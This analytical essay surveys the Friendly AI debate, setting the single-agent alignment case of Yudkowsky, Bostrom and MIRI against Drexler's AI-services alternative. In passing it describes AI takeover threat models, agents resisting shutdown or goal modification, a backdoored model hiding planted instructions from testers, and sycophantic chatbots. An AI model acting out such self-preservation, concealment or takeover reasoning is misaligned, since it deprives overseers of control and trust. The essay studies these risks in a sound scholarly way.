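# Friendly AI and its critics: must safety rest on perfectly aligning one all-powerful AI?

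## What Friendly AI is and how the dispute over it began

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined the term "Friendly AI" for a very powerful AI whose goals stay good for humanity even as it improves itself. He developed the idea in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, uses "friendly" as a technical term for an AI whose actions benefit people on the whole. The book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) also defines the term by outward behaviour and leaves open whether the machine would have anything like human friendship inside it.

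Proponents of Friendly AI think that one AI may become powerful enough to decide the future, and that safety therefore depends on giving it the right goals before that happens. Critics answer that this assumes advanced AI will be a single agent and that its goals must be almost exactly right.

### The basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, whether as one system or many. It would outperform physicists at physics and diplomats at negotiation, not just beat everyone at chess. Yudkowsky (2006) warned against picturing it as a very clever professor, because he argued that the village idiot and Einstein fit within the same small dot on a scale of intelligence that starts at the amoeba.

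An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about outcomes in the world. A thermostat very crudely resembles one, since it steers the house towards 73 degrees by turning on the cooling at 74 and the heating at 72. Yudkowsky used the thermostat to introduce goal-seeking, then added that a mind, unlike a thermostat, has a model of the world and a way of predicting which action leads to the desired state. An agent doesn't have to be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) gave the example of chess programs, which pursue a goal without consciousness.

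A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest expected number. The agent picks the action *a* that maximizes Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), the sum over all outcomes *o* of each outcome's probability given that action times its utility. Suppose an agent assigns 10 to a diamond and 0 to an empty box, and thinks the diamond is 70% likely to be in box B and 30% likely to be in box A. Box B then has an expected utility of 7 and box A has 3, so the agent takes B.

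The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for instance, care only about making paperclips. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible. LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* reproduces Yudkowsky's joke about people who overlook this point. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because being able to do something doesn't imply wanting to do it.

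*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A robot that aims only to win at chess has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, such a robot would also copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do either.

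*Recursive improvement* is AI progress that speeds up further AI progress. It can happen inside one system, such as when a program rewrites its own code to run faster and uses the extra speed to find the next rewrite. It can also happen across a research process, for example, when engineers use this year's AI tools to build next year's.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the last term, *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. Examples would include a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, a democratic world republic, and a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same basic values. Bostrom stressed that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents.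 He also thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. Because the definition is so broad, accepting that forecast does not require believing that a single AI will ever rule.

### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's book

The idea of Friendly AI is older than the term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) observed that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

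Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he sketched a route. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Good expected the machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" how many there were. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Another passage introduces the phrase "intelligence explosion" and calls the ultraintelligent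 machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers quote that passage, including Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good offered no method for making a machine docile. Yudkowsky attempted one in his 2001 book, where he split the task into three problems. *Content* is the problem of building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly. *Acquisition* is the problem of building one that can learn what Friendliness is, and *structure* is the problem of building one that wants to learn it. Yudkowsky thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He expected that the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he emphasized an architecture that could recover from them.

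Yudkowsky next proposed a goal for such an AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humankind. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agree.

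The clause about people's ideal of themselves matters most. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He gave rough measures of how the extrapolation can go wrong: *spread*, how unpredictable the result is; *muddle*, how much a person's wishes contradict one another; and *distance*, how hard the result would be to explain to the person as he is now. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. It also takes less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about. Where spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

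CEV was meant only as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers therefore "do not need to be perfect", though they must try to be. He was not much attached to the details. He called the essay obsolete two days after writing it and said he might scrap the whole idea within a year. He thought the hard part was making the AI's actual goal match the one its programmers had in mind, rather than choosing that goal. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a utility function that is best satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

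These texts circulated mostly among futurists. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) presented the argument in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In the draft, Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build a friendly AI doesn't make researchers a threat if they recognize their ignorance, but wrongly believing that their AI will be friendly does. He added that human intuition is a poor guide to AI, because two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. The chapter also describes a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence.

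By 2010 the idea had reached the leading AI textbook. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described the challenge as designing checks and balances for systems that will change, while recognizing that the designs themselves may be flawed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a far larger readership. In a review, Brundage (2015) described the book's three parts: the paths by which superintelligence might arrive, the dangers if it does, and strategies for dealing with them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, discussed why people might suddenly lose control of AI. It cited recursive improvement and "computing overhang", a stock of hardware large enough that the first capable AI software could immediately run at large scale.

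### Goals as the only protection

Friendly AI is a security approach in that its designers plan for the worst case. Yudkowsky explained this with a toll bridge, for which a conservative accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He chose the engineer's caution for Friendly AI. He assumed that the AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours of starting, and that it would have its own advanced nanotechnology and so would not need human cooperation. He also assumed that nobody could count on being able to shut it down, and that an AI with hostile thoughts would probably manage to hide them. He ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

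A security engineer would normally respond to a dangerous system with walls, monitors and rival powers. These assumptions rule out all three, leaving only the AI's own goals as protection. Yudkowsky did see some use for outside checks. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, urged the use of imperfect safety measures. In a later exchange over the essay, Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback that might reveal in time that an approach had failed and that its builders should abandon it, but he did not think tripwires could make an unsafe AI safe.

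Friendly AI is designed on the assumption that no outside defence will hold. Yudkowsky defended this assumption largely by pointing to the size of the stakes. He noted that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of a world-transforming AI should count for as much as the certainty of an AI that only runs traffic lights. He didn't fully endorse the arithmetic, but he thought the lesson was sound. The size of the stakes is a good reason to prepare for the worst case, but it isn't evidence that the worst case is likely.

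### Two premises

The critics object to two separate assumptions. The *single-agent premise* is that one AI agent will become powerful enough to determine the future. The *perfect-alignment premise* is that even a small error in such an agent's goals would be catastrophic. *Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves, or humanity as a whole, want.

Good's 1962 essay comes close to the single-agent premise without the perfect-alignment premise. He hoped there would eventually be one machine and relied on the United Nations to control it, so his plan did not require its motives to be exactly right. Someone can also consistently accept the perfect-alignment premise and reject the single-agent one, because the perfect-alignment premise is conditional. They can believe that a dominant agent with slightly wrong goals would ruin everything, and also that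 no agent will ever become dominant. Small errors might be deadly in a world with many AIs too. Yudkowsky listed as a cautious assumption that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity.

That entry comes from a table in which Yudkowsky sorted assumptions by how hard they make the problem. The table puts a single AI on the easy side and a society of diverse AIs on the hard side. He made one self-improving AI his default because he thought recursive improvement made it the most likely outcome, not because it was the worst case, so the premise should be judged as a forecast.

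The perfect-alignment premise fits his writings less well. In the exchange over Fox and Sotala's essay, he denied that Friendly AI was about "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He worried that an AI might rewrite itself a billion times. If each rewrite carries an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, the chance that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is practically zero when *p* is one in a million and *n* is a billion. The AI must therefore be extremely reliable at *preserving* its goals, but this does not show that the first description of human values must be flawless. Both *Creating Friendly AI* and the CEV essay allow for errors in that description, provided the AI can correct them.

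### The critics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised an early objection in 2003, when he criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines and called for public regulation of AI. In 2012 Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, looked to security and law for protection, rather than to goals designed into an AI.

K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, wrote an admiring blurb for Yudkowsky's book in 2001. In 2019 he published a rival model, comprehensive AI services, in which a growing set of bounded services together have general intelligence and no single agent needs to have it. In 2025 researchers on multi-agent safety argued that interactions among many AI systems create risks that aligning each system separately would not remove.

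## The case for aligning one powerful agent

The fullest recent statement of the argument these critics reject is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply that disputes the book's wording, quotes its central claim: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone dies. MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025, makes the same case more briefly. Combined with the older work of Omohundro and Bostrom, the argument runs as follows:

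1. AI capability can grow quickly and go far past the human level.
2. An AI that gets far enough ahead gains a decisive advantage over anyone who might oppose it.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals give an agent reason to seize resources and remove obstacles.
5. Once the agent has its advantage, nobody can correct an error in its goals.
6. The goals must therefore be right before then.

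### Speed and advantage

MIRI expects AI to pass the human level without pausing there, mostly for physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding processors to a machine is easier than enlarging a brain that has to fit through the birth canal. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days, without studying any human games. Go is an easy case, since its rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself, which is impossible with something like a drug trial. MIRI concedes part of this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not get the shopping done a hundred times faster. But it expects a fast mind to plan and simulate more, as the designers of space probes do, and so to need fewer tests.

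As a lower bound on superintelligence, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI concludes that such an AI would defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. Whether one project could get that far ahead of all the others is a separate question, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online in 2008.

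Bostrom's threshold is even lower. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of his book, explains his "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a patient and prudent singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the reachable universe. Human intelligence already seems to pass. However, the definition assumes that the singleton has no opponents, so a mind could pass the threshold without being able to get rid of its rivals.

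### Why a trained system may act as if it wanted things

The orthogonality thesis is that a capable system could have almost any goal, but such a system might have no goals at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the ability to do difficult things comes with goal-seeking. In the book's *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

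*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the book's online supplement, traces this behaviour through a series of cases. If a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67 degrees, the thermostat will run the heater forever because it can't learn. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, up to forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably do better, and will look for different twigs if the first ones are rotten.

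Each of these can deal with a wider range of obstacles than the one before. Similarly, a driver who has learned the street map can plan a route between two new points, while one who has memorised a list of turns cannot. Natural selection favoured the equivalent of the map because it works in more situations. On this argument, AI training should favour it for the same reason, gradually and without anyone intending it. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the stronger claim that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wanted things are "more-or-less the same fact". For example, a chess program that wins however you move is one that steers the board towards checkmate.

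This argument is persuasive about behaviour within a task. But a chess program stops when the game is over, and getting better at chess doesn't give it goals for what happens to the board afterwards. To show that an agent would plan for the whole future, the argument must also assume tasks with very long horizons, or goals that carry over from one task to the next.

In *Computers Don't Want*, a review of the book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects this way of reasoning. He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that follows instructions and has no desires. He grants that simple instructions can produce behaviour that nobody understands, and cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine a program's behaviour from its code. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat complexity as evidence of agency, and he attributes any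 appearance of goals in an AI to its training. He says that the book "substitutes metaphor for mechanism", and he worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

The supplement *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* offers a general answer to this kind of objection, though it isn't a reply to Fortnow. It warns against imagining AIs as people, but also against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that anything made of mechanical parts must be rigid and blind. The best way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to ask which move is most likely to win. AIs that succeed at harder tasks will act as if they want things because acting that way helps them succeed.

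Fortnow's position is closer to the argument he reviews than it sounds. He accepts that training might produce goal-oriented behaviour, and the argument depends only on that behaviour. A program that reliably blocks every attempt to switch it off is dangerous whether or not it wants anything. One commenter on the review suggested that Rice's theorem actually supports the argument, because if we can't predict a system from its low-level workings, its apparent goals may be the better guide. Fortnow's point about training still matters, because if goal-seeking comes from training, perhaps developers can train for the right goals.

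### Why the goals would be wrong

MIRI thinks developers have very little of this control. It separates *outer alignment*, choosing a goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue, from *inner alignment*, getting the chosen goal into the AI. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because current methods reward a system's outputs and don't let anyone install or verify the aims behind them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also from the book's supplement, argues that training on human writing doesn't solve this, because learning to predict many different people is different from being one of them.

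Soares explained the problem by analogy with evolution in a podcast interview, Greenberg's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to a healthy diet, but it led to an unhealthy one after people invented Oreos and Doritos. Likewise, natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but they invented birth control.

He used the analogy to explain why helpful chatbots don't reassure him. Someone watching early humans could have believed that they cared about reproduction itself, or that they cared about other things that happened to lead to it. Humans would have had plenty of children either way, so the children aren't evidence for one explanation over the other. Similarly, an AI that is helpful in training might be pursuing helpfulness, or some other goal that happens to produce helpful behavior in training.

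Soares therefore looks for cases where the two theories make different predictions. His main example is chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. If you ask these systems what to do for someone with symptoms of psychosis, they say to tell the person to get some sleep, but in real conversations they sometimes did the opposite. Soares admits that the case is ambiguous, because developers had rewarded the systems for pleasing users, and flattery pleases users. I think these cases are good evidence that training missed its target, but weak evidence about how far a more capable system would stray from it.

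### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the classic reason to expect that an agent pursuing a wrong goal would affect other people, which makes the wrong goal matter more. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He argued that goal-seeking systems would try to understand their own workings and improve themselves. As they improved, they would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and behave more like the rational agents of economics. He expected almost all of them to protect themselves and seek resources, as his chess robot would, and also to protect their utility functions from modification and use their resources efficiently.

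An agent's drive to protect its goals follows from how it evaluates a change to them. Suppose a machine values only paperclips. It expects to make a million paperclips if its owners leave it alone, and ten if they convert it to making staples. It has to judge the conversion by its current utility function, which gives staples no value, so preventing the conversion is worth 999,990 paperclips to it.

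The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take control.

MIRI applies the drives to an AI that is indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the matter and energy that people live on, and it would have reason to stop them from building another superintelligence with different goals. Even if it ignored them, its factories might produce enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI doesn't expect trade to save anyone. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. For example, people stopped "trading" with horses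 once they had cars. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

### Only one try

Engineers usually make complicated systems safe by letting them fail, finding out why and trying again. MIRI thinks this won't work for superintelligence, because an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a real chance, so testing the first wouldn't show how the second would behave. Similarly, watching a politician use power in a board game, when he knows he is being watched, wouldn't show how he would use real power.

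MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model given secret instructions during training concealed them during evaluations. The model also reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. The researchers planted the instructions themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can hide an aim from its testers, but not that ordinary training would give it such an aim.

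This step is hard to test if, as MIRI says, people could only check a theory of how a superintelligence behaves in power by giving one power. But MIRI also treats misbehaviour by today's systems as a warning. If misbehaviour makes MIRI's view more likely to be true, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely.

People who accept much of the argument have disagreed about what to do. Fox and Sotala preferred a method with a 40% chance of delivering 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of complete safety. Multiplying these out gives 16% against 10%. Yudkowsky replied that the 40% figures were an illusion, and that anyone who worked through such a method in detail would find its chance of failure close to 100%. MIRI now thinks researchers are nowhere near being able to get the goals right. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90% without an aggressive policy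 response, and it wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

### Which steps need a single agent

Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, criticises a long tradition of treating AI capabilities as properties of agents and picturing weak humans against a cohesive, supercapable "them". Some introductions to alignment do start this way. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* asks readers to imagine a singleton that can shape the world according to its goals, then explains why those goals would have to match human interests. But the argument may not depend on everything these introductions assume.

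Fast growth doesn't require a dominant agent. A research field that uses its own AI tools to build better ones could speed up with nobody in charge.

A *decisive advantage* can be over everyone, including rival AIs, or only over humans. Yudkowsky's first-mover effect and Bostrom's singleton involve an advantage over everyone, which only one agent can have. MIRI claims only that superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over humans. A hundred AIs could all have that advantage, even if none of them could beat the others.

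*Intelligence without good goals* is a claim about each system separately, so it doesn't matter how many there are or how powerful they become.

*Seizing resources* requires powerful agents, but not a single all-powerful one. An agent that has a use for something has a reason to take it only if taking it is better than buying it, as MIRI's own answer about comparative advantage implies. An AI among equals who punished theft would have to consider the punishment.

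The number of agents matters most for *no correction*. By definition, nobody can correct an all-powerful agent, but if there are several powerful agents, the others might restrain a faulty one, provided they are able to and have some reason to.

"Getting the goals right first" can be read as a warning or a plan. The warning is that people shouldn't create superintelligent agents with bad goals, whether one or several. The plan is to give one AI good goals and rely on it to keep everyone safe. Friendly AI's critics are right that the plan, unlike the warning, depends on a single dominant agent, because a well-meaning AI without dominance couldn't stop others from doing harm. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a version of this plan in which developers coordinate to slow the race and improve their chances of aligning the singleton "during the final critical moments". It says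 this seems largely to be the stated strategy of the leading Western labs, and contrasts it with a fairly stable balance among many AIs that compete and cooperate.

### Several misaligned AIs

In the book's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that one AI might plausibly come to dominate, but that this is "a hard call". They use "a single AI" to mean any amount of powerful machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself, so a million copies working towards the same end would count as one.

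They then suppose that there really are many distinct AIs, which need property rights and laws to get along. They see no reason why those laws should protect humans. You wouldn't think a farmer was a thief for taking a hen's eggs, or refuse to do business with him. An AI could likewise take everything that humans own without losing the trust of the other AIs. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one.

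Some people who make this case doubt that humans would keep power over advanced AI even if the law already gave them most of the property. They compare this to a city whose laws put mice in charge and require the human residents to obey them. They can't say when or how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that the mice would not keep real power for long.

If every powerful AI is indifferent to people, this reply is hard to resist, since adding more indifferent AIs doesn't give people an ally. But the critics don't have to defend that scenario. Unlike the mice, which have no humans on their side, people might have some powerful AIs that reliably served them and could enforce their rights. The reply also mostly concerns a time when humans have nothing left to offer or threaten. Before then, AIs that were only somewhat more capable than people might still do better by bargaining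 with them. The examples of the hens and mice also don't show whether AIs would cooperate with each other as smoothly as the reply claims.

### Alignment work on today's models

Much everyday alignment work does not depend on these arguments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main technique that MIRI discusses, developers train a model to produce answers that human evaluators would rate highly. A company can use it to make a customer-service chatbot more polite without taking a position on singletons.

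*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", not love for humanity. It also claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, which leaves room to care about alignment while rejecting the premise that it must be perfect. O'Keefe et al. (2025) want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. Their proposal covers ordinary agents working for many different employers, and none of these agents needs to be capable of taking over the world.

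MIRI objects that human feedback trains behaviour without instilling the goals behind it, just as teaching a tiger not to eat you doesn't make it care whether you live. MIRI also expects the method to fail when AIs propose solutions that their evaluators can't understand well enough to rate. Both problems would arise with many AIs as much as with one.

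## The case for AI services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asked why anybody would need to build the kind of superintelligent agent whose behavior Yudkowsky and MIRI try to predict. He proposed that AI could match and then far exceed human ability as a growing collection of services, none of which has to be generally intelligent by itself. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked alongside Bostrom, and assembled it from documents he had been sharing with safety researchers since 2016.

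Drexler had taken a similar position on nanotechnology, advocating machinery that manufactures things with atomic precision rather than tiny machines that copy themselves. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) saw a clear parallel between the two positions.

Rohin Shah's summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines a service as AI that carries out a particular task within set limits on results, resources and time. Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services (CAIS). It becomes general because one of the services is making new services. Suppose a hospital wants help scheduling its operating theatres and no existing system does that. One service asks the staff what they need, others propose a design and build it, and another looks for ways it could fail. Others then monitor its performance and send out upgrades. The collection can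 take on any new task this way without containing a single system that can do everything.

### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler starts from the fact that people already improve AI through research. He argues that AI will gradually become able to automate or speed up every human task, and therefore all of AI research, including the parts people still do by hand.

By 2017 researchers had begun to automate AI development in small ways, with programs that searched for good training settings, better learning rules and better neural network designs. People still had to decide where the programs should search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But these tools let researchers test ideas faster, and some of those ideas led to better tools.

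No program in this loop has to rewrite itself. One program helps design chips and another looks for better network designs, and neither needs information about the other's task or goals for the wider world. Drexler regards a self-modifying general agent as a possible product of this process, not a part of it. He also doubts that such an agent would be simpler to build, since it would need all the same research skills, and combining them in one system wouldn't reduce their number.

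If people still do a tenth of the research work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, even if machines finish the rest instantly. Progress "without obvious bound", as Drexler puts it, therefore requires almost complete automation. He expects research to approach that point gradually, task by task.

He also argues that in the usual takeover story, an AI first becomes good at improving AI and only later becomes good enough at everything else to seize control. At the first stage, its developers could package it as a self-improving agent, but they could also use it as an excellent research tool, speeding up their existing research and inspecting the results as they go. This is a good reason to think developers would have a choice. That choice helps them less if the second stage follows within weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky assumed it might.

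Competition might still push developers to remove people from the research loop. Drexler replies that people may slow research down if they do some of the work themselves, but they can also set its aims and watch for trouble from outside the loop. He adds that basic research, such as work on training methods, needn't affect the world directly, unlike the products that companies later build with it. That is true only if the systems inside the loop can't reach anything outside it, which depends on how securely developers run them.

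If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single agent, so predicting an explosion doesn't support the single-agent premise. But he accepts that if progress is fast and the tools are privately owned, one organisation could get far ahead of the others.

### Building a system and using it

People learn on the job, but Drexler points out that AI developers usually separate learning from doing the work. They train a system, test it and release a fixed version. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to contain the system that trained it.

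Self-driving cars show why companies might prefer this arrangement. A manufacturer can collect the experience of a million cars, train one new version on all of it, test that version and send it to the whole fleet. The fleet gains experience a million times faster than a car learning only from its own trips, and each car bears a millionth of the training cost.

The separation also lets developers limit a system without understanding its inner workings. They can restrict what information it receives and how much it can store, wipe its memory between tasks, or train it on a narrow range of problems. A fixed version is easier to test because it doesn't change over time.

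Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" hides the separation between learning and ability. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent. Good and Bostrom defined superhuman intelligence by what a machine can do, so a machine could meet their definitions without learning anything while in use.

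Shah replied that this doesn't address the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while they are running. A system can do this even after its training has ended if it has an external memory to write to and consult. Ngo added that a system that picked up new tasks quickly, as people do, would be very useful because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Both points limit what Drexler has shown. Developers can separate learning from use, but they have to keep choosing to, and an assistant that never learns its employer's habits may lose out to one that does.

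### The translation example

Drexler uses translation to argue that a system can be safe even if it knows a lot about the world. A perfect translation system would need to understand people's motives, chemistry papers and jokes about sport. It might know more about the human world than anyone alive. Yet its task would still be to take in one piece of text and return another, and the task would end once it had done so.

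Drexler took his evidence from Google's translation systems of the time. Google trained one model on 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The model did almost as well as the best single-pair models, though it had no more parameters than a model for one pair. Researchers who looked inside such systems found that sentences produced similar patterns when they had the same meaning, whatever their language, and clearly different patterns when they didn't. He took this as a sign that the systems represented meaning in a form largely independent of language.

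Developers could build translation systems without writing down exactly what translation is, because the examples, the scoring and the limits on computing power defined the task well enough. Much of the difficulty of Friendly AI lies in stating what people want, but if a task has natural limits, its developers may not need a theory of human values to keep a system within them.

Translation is a very favourable case, however. Each job is short, people can check the result, and the system doesn't have to act on the world. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. As a counterexample, he described a company that runs itself and applies the same broad understanding to maximising profit, which he thought could create enormous risks. The safety of a very knowledgeable system therefore depends on its task, and his argument gives no reason to expect safety when the task lacks natural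 limits.

### Goals that end with the task

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a superintelligence could have a terrible goal, but Drexler uses it to argue that a superintelligence can also have a goal that ends after two seconds.

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence covers only goals that concern the future, so it doesn't apply to Google's translator, whose only goal is to translate the current sentence. Taking over a data centre wouldn't help it do that, because it would finish the sentence long before the takeover.

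The condition can be written as an inequality. A system gains from seizing a resource only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*

where *p*₀ is its chance of success without the resource, *p*₁ is its chance with it, *V* is the value it puts on success, and *C* is what the seizure costs it. For the translator, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are practically equal, so even a tiny cost is enough to deter it.

Suppose a system has one year to find a drug, and seizing extra laboratories might raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%. If it values success at 100 and counts the seizure as a loss of 10, its expected gain of 30 outweighs the loss, so it has a reason to seize them. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off before the year ends. Shah's summary makes an exception for such cases, since the usual subgoals return if they help with the task before time runs out.

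Drexler himself reports another difficult case. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to him that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal is narrow in subject but sets no limit on effort. By 2023 Drexler was stating the requirements more fully. The objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and it must also penalize the system for the resources it uses and for its effects on anything outside the task. In the inequality, *C* must therefore be large enough to account for the harm done to other people. Working out what to penalize brings back some of the problem of specifying human values, although for one task at a time.

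The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent system could have a bounded goal or a terrible one, but that doesn't establish which one training will produce. Drexler argues that developers reward speed and economy, so training should remove any thinking that doesn't help with the task, and a well-optimised component will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument applies to thoughts that waste effort, but training wouldn't remove a thought that improved the system's score in a way its developers hadn't intended, such as a plan to fool whoever does the scoring.

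### When the plan is the danger

A service that only writes plans has a bounded task, but someone may carry out the plan. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a planner told to cure cancer couldn't finish on time and within budget, yet produce a plan that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might stop it. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry might skip that review and have machines carry out the plan directly.

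Shah agreed that he had overlooked this. The dangerous subgoals would now be in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt that this was easier to deal with, since people can read a plan and ask for one that interprets the request sensibly, but he had trouble saying why. His intuition has some merit, because a written plan can't resist inspection as an agent might. But that protects people only while somebody reads and understands the plans.

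The same question comes up in the argument over whether AI must "want" things in order to do long tasks. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one person said he could plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. Another replied that this changed the topic from planning without a particular desire to planning without any desires. Drexler needs only planning without a particular desire. His planner can aim to produce a good plan, provided that it doesn't also aim to see the plan carried out.

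Even if each AI service kept to its task, some of the patterns Omohundro predicted would appear. Drexler notes that self-driving cars avoid crashes, useful software gets copied and maintained, and successful systems attract money and computing power. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a biologist's word for movements such as a plant's turning towards light, and denies that they make the whole economy of services one agent with a will.

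### Would services keep up with agents?

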